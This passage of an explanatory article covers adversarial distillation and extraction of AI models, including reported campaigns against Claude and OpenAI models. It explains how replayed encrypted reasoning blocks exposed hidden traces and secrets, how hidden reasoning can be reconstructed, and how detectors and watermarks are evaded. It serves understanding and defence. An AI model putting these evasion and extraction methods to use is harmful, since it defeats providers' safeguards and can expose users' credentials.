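Liu and colleagues found that books with more ratings on the website Goodreads tended to have higher coverage. Popular books probably appear in training data many times, in full and in quotations, and repetition makes a model more likely to memorise a text. The easiest text to extract is therefore often text an attacker could find elsewhere.

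A private letter that appears once is much harder to extract, even if an attacker can tell that it was in the training data. Hayes and colleagues took a model with 140 million parameters and tried to extract the 713 texts that LiRA had correctly identified as training data. Even for the easiest of these, an attacker who supplied the first 50 tokens would have needed about 230,000 attempts to have a 90% chance of getting the next 50. Commercial models are far larger and can memorise more.

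## How much of a model's ability can be copied through its interface?

An attacker without access to a model's weights or training data can still train another model to behave like it. The attacker sends the first model many questions, saves the answers and trains the second model on them. In this method, called distillation, the model that answers is the teacher and the model that learns from it is the student.

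Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller versions that cost less to run, and OpenAI offers business customers tools to do the same. The disputes are about companies that distil a competitor's model without permission, often against its terms of use. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for large AI developers, calls this adversarial distillation.

### Learning from a teacher's answers

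The developer first decides what to ask, and CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, points out that the choice and number of questions let a developer target specific skills. For example, a company that wants a better programming assistant will send mostly programming tasks. The developer then collects the teacher's answers, usually discards clearly wrong ones, and trains the student to predict each remaining answer one token at a time.

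Training lowers the student's loss on the teacher's answer. Most membership tests use this loss too. For an answer of $n$ tokens, the loss is the average of $-\log q_t(y_t)$, where $q_t(y_t)$ is the probability the student gives to the token the teacher wrote at position $t$.

If the interface also returns the teacher's probability for every token in the vocabulary, the student can learn from the words the teacher might have written:

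$$L_{\text{full}} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \sum_{v} p_t(v) \log q_t(v)$$

Here $p_t(v)$ and $q_t(v)$ are the teacher's and the student's probabilities for token $v$ at position $t$, and the inner sum runs over the whole vocabulary.

Suppose both models are completing the sentence "Your sofa will arrive on", and only three words are possible.

| Next word | Teacher's probability | Student's probability |
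|---|---|---|
| Thursday | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Friday | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Monday | 0.1 | 0.5 |

If the teacher outputs "Thursday" and the student is trained on that word alone, the student's loss is −log 0.2, or 1.61, and training pushes its probability for Thursday towards 1. If the student is trained on the teacher's full probabilities, its loss is 1.40 and can fall no lower than 0.90, which it reaches when its probabilities match the teacher's. The student also learns that Friday is plausible and Monday isn't.

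If a model gives "Friday" a probability of 30%, about three in ten repeated answers will be "Friday", so an outsider can estimate the probabilities by asking the same question many times. Seeing the full probabilities takes fewer questions, but most commercial APIs now withhold them, so outsiders distil models mainly from their text answers.

### Using the teacher as a grader

A teacher model can also score several of the student model's answers to the same question against a list of criteria, and training then makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. This is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores for its own attempts instead of imitating examples.

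Suppose the student writes four replies to a customer's complaint, and the teacher scores them 9, 6, 5 and 4. A common method subtracts the average, 6, leaving 3, 0, −1 and −2. Training then makes the first reply more likely and the last two less likely.

Anthropic says DeepSeek used Claude as a grader in this way. It also says some distillers wanted Claude to write tens of thousands of tasks to train their own models on.

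A score carries much less information than a full answer, but it applies to the student's own mistakes. Training on scores also keeps the teacher's sentences out of the student's training data, so the copying would probably be harder to recognise from the student's style.

### Why the student doesn't get the teacher's parameters

Both losses compare only the two models' outputs, and many different sets of parameters can produce similar text. The student usually starts from weights its own developer has trained, and it can have fewer layers, a different vocabulary and a fraction of the teacher's size. A distilled student can therefore give nearly the same answers as its teacher without sharing any parameter values with it. The attacks on OpenAI's small models, by contrast, recovered specific parameter values from the last layer.

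The copy tends to be uneven. A student trained on thousands of maths solutions may be no better at programming than before. It also lacks the search tools, databases and filters used with the teacher. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the student's ability depends partly on how many outputs the attacker can get and how much computing power they have for training.

The teacher's safeguards are particularly likely to be lost in copying. A student learns to refuse dangerous requests only if its training data include refusals, and someone collecting useful answers has little reason to keep refusals. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* warns that a student could learn skills useful in cyberattacks from harmless answers about coding and defence, then help with attacks that the teacher would have refused.

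### The reported campaigns

American companies have published figures for several campaigns against their models.

| Campaign | Reported volume | Reported accounts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek against Claude | More than 150,000 exchanges | Part of about 24,000 for the first three rows |
| Moonshot AI against Claude | More than 3.4 million exchanges | Hundreds |
| MiniMax against Claude | More than 13 million exchanges | Part of the same 24,000 |
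| Alibaba against Claude | 28.8 million exchanges | About 25,000 |
| Campaign against Google's Gemini | More than 100,000 prompts | – |
| Campaign against OpenAI's models, July 2026 | 16,000 requests in two days | More than 4,000 |

The figures come from the companies whose models were targeted, and they measure different things. OpenAI counted only requests that fitted a pattern for extracting hidden reasoning, while Anthropic counted exchanges of every kind. One exchange might be a single score or a long programming task. The 25,000 Alibaba accounts that Anthropic reported may also overlap with the pool of nearly 5,000 described earlier.

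Anthropic described the first three campaigns in February 2026. DeepSeek accounted for less than 1% of their combined exchanges and MiniMax for nearly four-fifths. DeepSeek focused on reasoning and grading, and in some requests it had Claude rewrite answers to politically sensitive questions so they would pass Chinese censorship. Moonshot and MiniMax focused mainly on programming and tool use. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

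To identify the companies, Anthropic compared network addresses, payment methods and request metadata (the technical details attached to each request). It says the metadata led to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also compared the timing of MiniMax's campaign with MiniMax's published product plans. Some other companies reported seeing the same actors. These records have not been published, but if they are accurate, they are much better evidence than a resemblance between two models' answers.

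OpenAI has also accused DeepSeek, telling a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to access American models, according to Just Security, an online law and policy journal.

OpenAI attributes a core group of the accounts in the July campaign to people associated with Moonshot, but doesn't know whether everyone involved belonged to one operation. The activity began on 1 July and peaked on 24 and 25 July, and OpenAI connected similar prompts to more than 15,000 users before it stopped the campaign by 28 July, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* notes that OpenAI didn't say how many requests succeeded or how many of the users had links to Moonshot. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*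 says the operators didn't break its encryption or get into stored conversations.

Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?* raises the possibility that Moonshot used OpenAI's models to help train Kimi K3, which it released on 16 July. This campaign is unlikely to have contributed much, because OpenAI saw only low-volume activity before the release and the peak came eight days after it. Most of the requests could have helped only a later model.

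### What the accused companies say

In July, Moonshot denied creating Kimi K3 by distillation, Tom's Hardware reports. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the time that it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models. Moonshot's denial covers only one model and came before Anthropic's September report and OpenAI's account of the July campaign, so it doesn't address most of the later allegations.

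The accusations against DeepSeek go back to early 2025. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) recount in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* that rebuttals followed, including one from DeepSeek's researchers, and that American companies renewed the accusations in 2026.

A centre at Fudan University in Shanghai (2026) defends distillation more broadly, as a widely accepted industry technique that American companies now present as theft and a threat to national security. Developers everywhere do use the technique, but that doesn't explain why a company would need thousands of accounts under false names, which are the basis of much of Anthropic's complaint.

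### Why reasoning traces are worth stealing

Many recent models write a reasoning trace before they answer, in which they try an approach, check it and sometimes start again. The answer to a maths problem may be a single number, while the trace runs to several pages. A student model trained on the trace can imitate the method instead of having to discover one from the answer alone.

Under the loss formula, a three-token answer gives the student three predictions to learn from. DeepSeek's R1, which shows its reasoning traces, wrote about 6,100 reasoning tokens per question in one set of tests, and each one adds another prediction.

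OpenAI, Anthropic and Google therefore hide the full trace and show customers a summary at most. Some distillers have asked for the reasoning instead. Anthropic says DeepSeek prompted Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind answers it had already finished. These explanations may not match how Claude reached the answers, but a clear explanation can still be good training material.

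### A flaw in the way companies hid reasoning

*Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to read hidden traces from all three companies. The companies returned each trace to the customer's software as an encrypted block, which the software sent back with its next request so that the model could continue its work. That way, the companies didn't have to store the traces.

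The companies had not tied these blocks to one conversation or account, and often not to one model. In tests in early July 2026, the researchers got weaker models to reveal what stronger models from the same company had written, without having to break the encryption or persuade the stronger models to disclose their reasoning.

The original traces are secret, so the researchers couldn't check the recovered text word for word. Instead, they compared its length with the number of reasoning tokens the companies reported for billing. On 120 programming problems, the two figures were close for most traces. This suggests they recovered nearly all the text, but a similar length doesn't rule out mistakes in individual sentences.

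The same flaw exposed other people's secrets. Programmers often publish records of their sessions with AI agents, and these records can include encrypted blocks that the programmers cannot read. The researchers collected 6,708 such sessions and decoded 315,320 blocks. About 5% of the sessions leaked at least one sensitive item. The items in sessions from real users included 62 API keys and 33 passwords. Some of the secrets appeared nowhere in the visible conversation, perhaps because the user had deleted them before publishing. In other cases, the user had asked the agent to remove private details, and the agent had first listed them in its hidden reasoning.

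Another researcher, Green, had reported in May that the blocks worked outside their original conversations. Green said the companies didn't accept that this had security implications. All the companies acknowledged the later report from Panfilov and colleagues, who could not repeat their attacks afterward.

OpenAI says it blocked a method that let someone with another user's encrypted reasoning recover its contents. Its GPT-6.2 models, released in November, also tie reasoning to the conversation that produced it, according to OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026). If someone rewrites an earlier message, the system discards the reasoning that followed. Older models with weaker protections can no longer read the new models' reasoning.

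Attackers had found the weakness before these fixes. OpenAI says some operators in the July campaign moved encrypted reasoning from one conversation to another. In its September report, Anthropic accuses Moonshot of doing much the same with Claude, according to Tom's Hardware.

Panfilov and colleagues also looked for signs that Kimi K3 had learned from Claude's reasoning. When they started K3's reasoning with a short piece of recovered text from Claude Opus 4.8, K3's answers became more like Claude's, and in some cases almost identical. The Stack's *Stolen valor* reports that the research also implicated GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

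The researchers call this part of their analysis exploratory. A language model tends to continue in whatever style it is given, so any capable model would probably move somewhat towards Claude's style. Even an unusually strong resemblance wouldn't show how Moonshot got Claude's text. The company could have trained on published Claude sessions or bought transcripts from a reseller.

### Rebuilding the reasoning from what customers can see

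An attacker who can't recover the real reasoning trace may be able to write a useful substitute. In *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026) trained a model to expand a question, an answer and a summary into detailed reasoning, using traces from an open model that shows them in full. They then applied the trained model to 10,000 answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini and trained two small student models on the results.

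The students were versions of Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama with 7 and 8 billion parameters. The table gives the percentage of questions they answered correctly on MATH500, a set of competition maths problems, and JEEBench, which covers physics, chemistry and maths. The team built one reconstruction model using the full R1 and another using a small, much weaker version of it.

| Additional training data | Qwen, MATH500 | Qwen, JEEBench | Llama, MATH500 | Llama, JEEBench |
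|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2 | 28.3 | 42.1 | 16.6 |
| GPT-5.4 mini's answers | 68.4 | 27.6 | 13.0 | 6.3 |
| Its answers and summaries | 19.8 | 1.6 | 16.4 | 5.5 |
| Traces reconstructed with R1's help | 76.0 | 43.7 | 52.4 | 19.9 |
| R1's own traces | 72.2 | 43.7 | 59.6 | 23.8 |
| Traces reconstructed with the weak model's help | 73.2 | 31.6 | 48.3 | 16.8 |
| The weak model's own traces | 63.2 | 19.7 | 48.8 | 11.3 |

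The size of the gain depends heavily on the baseline. Llama's 52.4% on MATH500 is 39.4 points higher than its score after training on GPT-5.4 mini's answers, but that training had badly damaged the model. Compared with the original Llama, the gain is 10.3 points. Qwen's gains over the original model are 4.8 points on MATH500 and 15.4 on JEEBench.

R1's own traces were also about as useful as the reconstructed ones for Qwen, and more useful for Llama. Anyone can download R1, so in this experiment an attacker would have had little reason to copy GPT-5.4 mini. The team explains that the two models are about equally good at these tests, and expects reconstruction to help most when the teacher is much better than any open model the attacker has. The results with the weak model partly support this, since Qwen scored 31.6% on JEEBench with the reconstructed traces and 19.7% with the weak model's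 own. But 31.6% is just 3.3 points above the original Qwen's score.

The students also remained far behind their teacher. GPT-5.4 mini scored 85.1% on JEEBench, so the best Qwen student in the table closed only about a quarter of the gap. On a programming test, Qwen's score with the R1-based reconstructions didn't change, and Llama's fell by about three points. The team suspects that the reconstructed traces had a mathematical style that didn't suit programming.

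However, collecting the 10,000 answers cost only $173. A Qwen student trained on 15,000 answers scored 80.8% on MATH500 and 44.5% on JEEBench. DeepSeek's campaign was the smallest of the three that Anthropic reported in February, but its 150,000 exchanges with Claude were 15 times as many as the team used for its main results.

### What happens when the student keeps training

The students in that experiment got no further training, but a company building a commercial model would usually add reinforcement learning. Javaheri and colleagues tested distillation and reinforcement learning separately and together on maths questions. Reinforcement learning alone beat distillation alone in almost every case, and distillation followed by reinforcement learning beat both.

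Their explanation is that distillation increases the range of problems a student can solve when it gets many attempts. If a student has no chance of solving a problem, reinforcement learning has no correct attempt to reward. If distillation raises the chance to 2% per attempt, the student has about a 73% chance of solving the problem at least once in 64 attempts, and reinforcement learning can then make that solution more common.

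The quality of the stolen reasoning matters less when the student is then trained with reinforcement learning. Javaheri and colleagues had a weak, freely available model expand a teacher's summaries into full reasoning traces. After reinforcement learning, students that had started from these traces did about as well as students that had started from the teacher's real ones. The team had the resources to combine the two methods only on models with up to 3 billion parameters, so a large company might get different results. Panfilov helped write both this paper and the one on encrypted reasoning, which argues that real traces are considerably more valuable than visible answers.

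OpenAI's study of cyber skills, published in November 2026, supports a similar conclusion. The company trained two copies of a student model on a teacher model's work in programming and defensive cybersecurity. It trained one copy on the teacher's exact reasoning and the other on what a customer would see: the final answers, summaries of the reasoning and the teacher's use of tools.

After the first round of training, the student with the exact traces usually scored higher. OKDIARIO reports that after additional reinforcement learning, that student stayed ahead only at the largest amount of computation tested, and the other scored higher with less. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* says the advantage persisted at "higher inference budgets", meaning when the students could do more computation while answering.

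OpenAI concludes that protecting its models' reasoning may limit how much cyber skill a student model can acquire. The result at the largest budget supports this, and it could be the most relevant result, because an attacker may be willing to pay for a lot of computation to break into a valuable target. At smaller budgets, hiding the reasoning gave no lasting protection in this study. OpenAI has a commercial interest in keeping its models' reasoning secret, so its report of the less favourable results is more credible.

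### Is distillation the core of Chinese AI development?

The US National Security Agency (NSA), the US government's cybersecurity agency (CISA) and the FBI make the strongest claim about what distillation has achieved. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) calls distillation the "critical core" of model development at DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns.

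A large campaign shows that a company wanted the data badly, but doesn't show how much the data improved its models. The agencies say the six companies extracted billions of tokens. DeepSeek's V3 technical report says the company first trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens. Ten billion distilled tokens would be less than 0.1% of that.

That comparison probably understates how effective distillation is, because developers use much less data in the later stages of training, which teach a model to reason and follow instructions. In the experiment with GPT-5.4 mini, 10,000 reconstructed traces raised Qwen's JEEBench score by more than half. But Qwen could already read the questions and do much of the maths because of earlier training that cost far more than $173.

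The agencies also call DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading, because it omits the cost of distilled data. The figure also omits earlier research and failed experiments, and the price of the distilled answers is unlikely to be the largest omission. At GPT-5.4 mini's price of $4.50 per million output tokens, a billion tokens cost $4,500. Even ten billion tokens at ten times that price would cost $450,000. DeepSeek may have saved much more than that by not producing similar data itself.

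The advisory's dates are also a problem. It says DeepSeek distilled 12 American models "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train V3 and R1. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which came out in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in late September. DeepSeek released the original V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, when at most three of the 12 models were available.

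Later versions explain part of this. DeepSeek updated V3 in March 2025 and R1 in May, then released V3.1 in August and V3.2 in December. GPT-5 could have contributed to V3.2, and conceivably to V3.1, which came out two weeks after GPT-5. But the May version of R1 came out before GPT-5, and Sonnet 4.5 was released too late to count as "mid-2025". The agencies probably combined several periods and versions into one list. DeepSeek may well have used every model on it, but the list can't show that distillation produced the original R1.

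The section on Moonshot lists GPT-oss-20b among the distilled models. OpenAI published that model's weights for anyone to use, so not everything on the list was restricted technology. The agencies also say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic published Fable 5's system card, its safety and capability report, in June 2026, about five weeks before K3 came out. Such data could have improved K3 in the last stages of training, but Moonshot must have built most of the model before then.

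Independent researchers have mostly measured how much distillation helps small student models, and their results can't be converted into a percentage for DeepSeek or Kimi. The results do suggest that distillation works best as a starting point for further training. Adversarial distillation is important but not central, since CNAS lists it as one of three strategies, along with industrial espionage and efforts to get more computing power through smuggled chips, foreign hardware and domestic production.

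Anthropic puts it more mildly than the agencies, saying that the Chinese companies' progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. It also supports restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, and argues that people who don't know about these campaigns wrongly take Chinese progress as evidence that the restrictions don't work. That argument is stronger if more of the progress comes from distillation. OpenAI and Google compete with the same companies, and the three agencies are responsible for protecting American interests. Amazon and Google helped fund the academic study of GPT-5.4 mini.

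Despite these interests, the reports of campaigns could be true and the account records entirely accurate. But the American companies see only the requests that reach their models, so they can't tell which answers a competitor kept, how it used them, or how good its model would have been without them. Moonshot and DeepSeek know what they trained on, but have their own reasons to play down any copying.

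The most direct test would be to take a version of one of these companies' models from before its final stages of training, then complete those stages twice, once with the American models' answers and once without. Only the companies have everything needed to do that.

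## How do providers detect and limit extraction?

A provider can't see what a competitor does with its model's answers, but it can make the answers harder to collect. The simplest control is a limit on each account's use, which large campaigns get around by spreading their requests across many accounts. The 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported in February came from about 24,000 accounts, an average of about 670 each. The July campaign against OpenAI sent 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users, an average of about four each. No provider could set a limit low enough to stop that campaign, because it would also block ordinary customers after a few requests.

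Limits make a campaign harder to run. If Anthropic had allowed each account only 100 exchanges in total, the same 16 million exchanges would have taken 160,000 accounts. But that limit would also have cut off many honest customers within days, and an attacker who has automated registration can open more accounts.

### Linking accounts to each other

Providers look for accounts that seem to have the same owner. Anthropic says that DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent synchronised traffic, as if one program were dividing the work among them. Two accounts might pause together by chance, but if thirty accounts with different names all stop sending requests at 2:10 one morning and resume at 2:35, they probably have something in common.

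The wording of requests can also connect accounts. Anthropic published an approximation of one prompt it had seen repeatedly, which tells the model to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. An honest customer might well write such a prompt, but Anthropic became suspicious because variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill. In the largest campaign it has reported, with more than 151 million exchanges in three months, Anthropic linked the accounts because they all used the same fixed prompt, according to Khilar (2026) in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*.

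Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists further warning signs from the joint American advisory, including use around the clock, new subscriptions that quickly reach their maximum, and sudden changes in identifying metadata. Each has innocent explanations. For example, a company might run a job overnight, or a new customer might have subscribed for one big project. Several signs together are much stronger evidence than any one alone.

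A provider that has identified a network can close all its accounts at once. OKDIARIO reports that OpenAI does this when it confirms a violation, and that its actions against distillation in 2026 covered thousands to tens of thousands of accounts each week. Those numbers don't show how many owners soon returned with new accounts, or how many had done nothing wrong.

Attackers can also remove many of the links by paying with separate cards, adding random delays and stripping identifying details from requests. According to Anthropic, Moonshot's mixture of account types made its campaign harder to recognise as one operation. But a distiller still has to ask questions whose answers are useful for training, so researchers have tried to detect extraction from the questions themselves.

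### PRADA and its blind spots

*PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) introduced an influential early detector of extraction attacks on classifiers, such as those that recognise images. The detector measures how far each of a client's new queries is from the client's earlier ones. An ordinary client's distances roughly follow a bell curve. Attackers at the time often made queries by slightly altering earlier ones, which gave the distances a different pattern. In the team's own tests, PRADA detected every previously published attack without a false alarm.

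*D-ADD* (2025) reports that PRADA misses attacks whose queries come from ordinary photo collections, because the distances between those queries look normal.

PRADA also checks each client separately. In *AI Model Extraction Attacks*, Schwarzer, Loevenich and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of using many clients by sending 2,500 attack queries to a model that recognises handwritten digits, first from one client and then from 400 clients taking turns. Their version of PRADA began its test only after a client had sent 50 queries. Each of the 400 clients sent six or seven, so the test never started.

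| Attack | Attack queries flagged | Flagged queries that were attacks |
|---|---|---|
| One client | 46.2% | 100% |
| 400 clients, checked separately | 0% | – |
| 400 clients, checked together | 83.1% | 100% |
| 400 clients, checked together, with 99% ordinary queries mixed in | 99.3% | 1.0% |

Pooling the clients' queries worked until the attacker added ordinary queries as cover. The apparently high detection rate in the last row is misleading because only one query in a hundred was an attack, and a detector that flagged every query would also have been correct in 1% of its flags.

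The result may exaggerate the harm to honest clients. In the published method, the attacker's own clients send the cover queries, so many of the "false" flags would have been on those clients. Hiding 2,500 queries this way also takes about 250,000 queries in total. That many queries would be affordable with a cheap image classifier but could be very expensive with a leading language model, unless someone else pays for the cover traffic, as a reseller's customers do.

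*FlowGuard* (2026) describes a similar failure in tests on models that detect intrusions in energy systems. PRADA failed when clients coordinated, while FDINet, a detector designed for coordinated attacks, wrongly flagged 53% of legitimate queries. *FlowGuard* proposes blocking any query that differs too much from the system's normal data, regardless of who sent it. This is reasonable for a model with a narrow range of normal inputs, but people ask chatbots about almost anything, and a distiller's programming question can look exactly like a programmer's.

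### Finding groups in chat traffic

Detectors for language models usually compare whole batches of queries. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) describes one that converts each query into numbers representing its meaning, then checks whether an incoming batch differs from batches of ordinary traffic. It compares similarity within each batch with similarity between batches, using a calculation like the one Gao and colleagues used to tell models apart. The provider sets the detection threshold by measuring how much ordinary batches differ from one another, so it doesn't need examples of attacks.

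Honest customers also behave in coordinated ways, which makes detection difficult. Hundreds of students may ask about the same homework, and a company's scripts may send the same template from several accounts. When Khilar tried a detector of this type on a public collection of chatbot conversations, it raised false alarms 11.6% of the time, instead of the 1% its threshold should have allowed.

A detector can catch a campaign only if the campaign stands out more than the most distinctive group of ordinary users that week. Suppose a group of honest customers who behave exactly like the attackers appears in one week out of five, and the provider accepts false alarms in 1% of weeks. Khilar shows that no detector based on queries can catch the campaign in more than 5% of the weeks it runs. Because the two groups' queries look the same, a detector that flagged the attackers more often would also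 flag the honest group more often, and false alarms would exceed the 1% limit.

Khilar then built detectors of a different kind and tested them on simulated campaigns. Each campaign used 50 accounts within a group of 101 to 469, and each of the 50 sent no more queries than a typical user. The most robust detector looks for accounts that are unusual in the same way, regardless of how unusual each one is. For example, if ordinary users spend 2% of their queries on maths, an account that sends only maths questions is 98 percentage points above normal. An attacker who replaces half of those questions with ordinary queries cuts the gap to 49 points, but all 50 accounts still lean towards maths.

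Khilar finalised the detector's design, then tested it on 17 weeks of conversations not used to develop it. The detector caught campaigns made up of maths questions in every week. It caught campaigns in which half the queries were ordinary in 50–96% of weeks, depending on the set-up. Its false-alarm rate stayed below 2%.

These results depend on attackers making up a large share of the traffic. They were at least 10% of the accounts in each group, whereas 50 attackers among 100,000 customers would be 0.05%. When their share was 2.5% or less, Khilar found no detector that was both sensitive and reliable. An attacker who started slowly could also distort the detector's baseline for normal traffic, which cut detection of unpadded campaigns from 98% to 32%. The work is a single-author preprint on consumer chat, and results from a provider's own logs might be better or worse.

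Relays may be harder to detect than any campaign Khilar tested. Moonshot's gateway forwarded requests that real customers had written, at five or six a day per account. If those requests are no different from other customers', a detector can't identify them by their content. A gateway might still be detectable because it mixes several people's conversations in one account, but Khilar didn't simulate this.

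Query patterns look more useful for finding the rest of a campaign's accounts than for identifying the first few. When Khilar started with 30% of a campaign's accounts, which a provider might find from payment records, comparing queries recovered 96–100% of all its accounts. A real search would probably recover fewer, because the test assumed that the provider knew the campaign's size and had an ideally chosen threshold.

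### What hiding costs the attacker

An attacker can avoid detection by asking only what ordinary users ask, but may learn little from the answers. Suppose a share $p$ of ordinary queries would be useful for training a student model. Over $n$ queries, an attacker who imitates users gets $pn$ useful ones without standing out. According to Khilar, the number that the attacker can add to these before the best possible detector notices is roughly

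$$\sqrt{2p(1-p)\,n\ln(1/\alpha)}$$

where $\alpha$ is the false-alarm rate the provider accepts. In the chatbot conversations, 1.48% of queries were useful maths questions. Over twelve weeks at 1,640 queries a week, the attacker gets about 291 useful queries by imitation and can add only about 51 more. Four times as many queries would only double the 51. The formula assumes a provider that already knows which accounts to watch, so real attackers can get away with more.

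Khilar also trained a small student model on 3,000 queries from each type of campaign. The easily detected maths campaign raised the student's score on school maths problems by 10.4 points, while the best campaign that escaped every detector raised it by 4.4. Evading detection therefore cut the gain by more than half in this test, which used one student and one subject. It did not reduce the gain for another model that already had the skill and only needed to learn how to format its answers. That model gained 9.8 points from 100 maths questions, and natural-looking questions worked equally well.

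A provider could also test suspected accounts by slowing a group of them at random times and checking whether other accounts take over the work. In Khilar's simulations, this test caught every campaign that moved its requests to other accounts. But it also flagged an honest team 82–98% of the time when the team's software switched to a spare account after the first one slowed down. The test took twelve weeks.

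### Why most flagged accounts may be honest

Even a detector that rarely makes mistakes can flag far more honest customers than attackers, because honest customers are so much more numerous. Suppose a provider has a million accounts, of which 1,000 belong to extractors. A detector that catches 95% of extractors and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would flag 950 extractor accounts and 9,990 honest ones.

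| | Accounts | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extractors | 1,000 | 950 | 50 |
| Honest customers | 999,000 | 9,990 | 989,010 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,940 | 989,060 |

Fewer than 9% of the flagged accounts belong to extractors. If the provider banned every flagged account, it would ban more than ten honest customers for each extractor. To make half the flags correct, it would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 1% to about 0.1% while still catching as many extractors.

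A second test helps a lot if it makes different mistakes. Suppose the provider checks the 10,940 flagged accounts for shared payment details and timing, and this check also catches 95% of extractors and wrongly flags 1% of honest customers. About 903 extractors and 100 honest customers remain flagged, so nine in ten flags are now correct. The improvement is much smaller if both tests tend to flag the same honest people. For example, employees of one company may ask similar questions, pay with the same card and work the same hours.

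The proportions also change with the kind of account. If extractors mostly use new accounts, a provider that checks only those has fewer honest customers to flag by mistake, but it would miss old accounts that a reseller has bought or stolen.

### Giving away less in each answer

Since a provider can't catch every attacker, it may also try to make each answer less useful for copying. The most direct way is to withhold or round probabilities, which made the attacks on a model's last layer far more expensive. This does much less against someone who wants only a working imitation. Juuti and colleagues found that labels without probabilities were enough to train an accurate copy of a classifier. *D-ADD* describes a similar weakness in defences that distort the probabilities but keep the right answer on top, because an attacker can use only the top answer and ignore the rest.

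For language models, the equivalent measure is to replace the reasoning trace with a summary. This removes the richest training material, but a weaker model can expand summaries into usable reasoning, and with further training a student model may recover much of what was lost. Customers can also ask for explanations in other ways. The Frontier Model Forum warns that when a model grades someone else's work, an attacker can ask it to explain its whole method, including how it finds errors and weighs different qualities. Refusing these requests would also deny explanations to legitimate users, such as teachers.

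Encryption protects a reasoning trace while the customer's software holds it. After attackers and researchers found ways to replay encrypted traces, OpenAI tied each trace to the conversation that produced it. According to OKDIARIO, OpenAI also trains its models to refuse requests for their hidden reasoning while still explaining their answers, and uses classifiers to check requests and outputs. Some classifiers check the data a model passes to its tools, since an attacker could tell the model to write its reasoning there. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI also added checks that can hold back part of an answer while the model is still producing it.

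### OpenAI's tests of its new protections

In November 2026 OpenAI published results from its own tests of these measures. It had six AI models attack its systems and adapt to the responses. The table shows how often they succeeded on average.

| Attackers' target | GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards | GPT-6.2 Astra with its new safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning from an earlier request | 54.0% | 0.2% |
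| Reasoning from the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% |

The improvement is so large that it probably reflects a real change. But OpenAI chose the attackers, judged their success and has a commercial interest in the result. The models and the safeguards both changed, so the comparison doesn't show which change mattered more. One attacker can also do much better than the average suggests. If all six had equal weight and five always failed, the sixth could have succeeded 1.2% of the time and the average would still be 0.2%.

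Low success rates can still matter to an attacker who makes thousands of attempts. If each of the July campaign's 16,000 requests had a 0.2% chance of success, about 32 would work, or 144 at 0.9%, compared with 8,640 at the old rate. Either number would probably yield too little reasoning to train a useful model, but an attacker who found the 32 prompts that worked could reuse them until OpenAI noticed. The tests are also weak evidence about skilled human attackers, who might find methods that the six models didn't.

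The tests also don't cover copies of OpenAI's models on other companies' systems. In September, according to Tom's Hardware, OpenAI still had to bring those deployments up to the same standard of protection. The tests measured only the theft of hidden reasoning, and a distiller who collects ordinary answers and summaries doesn't need to defeat any of these safeguards.

### Watermarks that survive copying

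A watermark may help a provider prove distillation later, though it doesn't prevent it. In one common design, the software uses a secret key and the preceding tokens to divide the vocabulary in half at each step, then slightly raises the logits of the tokens in one half, the favoured tokens. Readers don't notice, but anyone with the key can count how many favoured tokens a text contains. A student model trained on enough of these answers may learn to produce some of the same tokens more often, and its own writing will then contain more of them than expected by chance.

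Suppose a provider collects 10,000 tokens from a competitor's model. Without the watermark, about 5,000 should be favoured, and chance would usually move the count by no more than 100. If the provider finds 5,200, chance alone would produce a count that high only about three times in 100,000. (This treats the tokens as independent, so a careful test would also run the count on models that couldn't have seen the watermarked text.)

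The watermark lowers quality somewhat, because the favoured word isn't always the best one. A writer can often replace "big" with "large", but the furniture shop's assistant can't replace "Thursday" with "Friday". Code and arithmetic, which distillers want, allow even fewer substitutions, so a provider has to accept either a weak watermark or more mistakes in those subjects.

Distillers can also weaken the watermark by having another model rewrite the answers before training, or by mixing in text from other sources. If they use the teacher model only to score the student model's work, the teacher produces hardly any text that could carry a watermark.

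A clear watermark in a student model is good evidence that it learned from another model but, like Kimi K3's resemblance to Claude, doesn't show how the developer got the text. A provider also needs account records to show who broke the rules.

Khilar also mentions honeypots, which are bait used to expose a thief. Here, a provider could include an invented fact only in its answers to suspected accounts. If a competitor's next model repeats the fact, the provider has strong evidence that the competitor trained on those answers. But a paying customer who is wrongly suspected would also receive the false information.

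### Making answers bad for training

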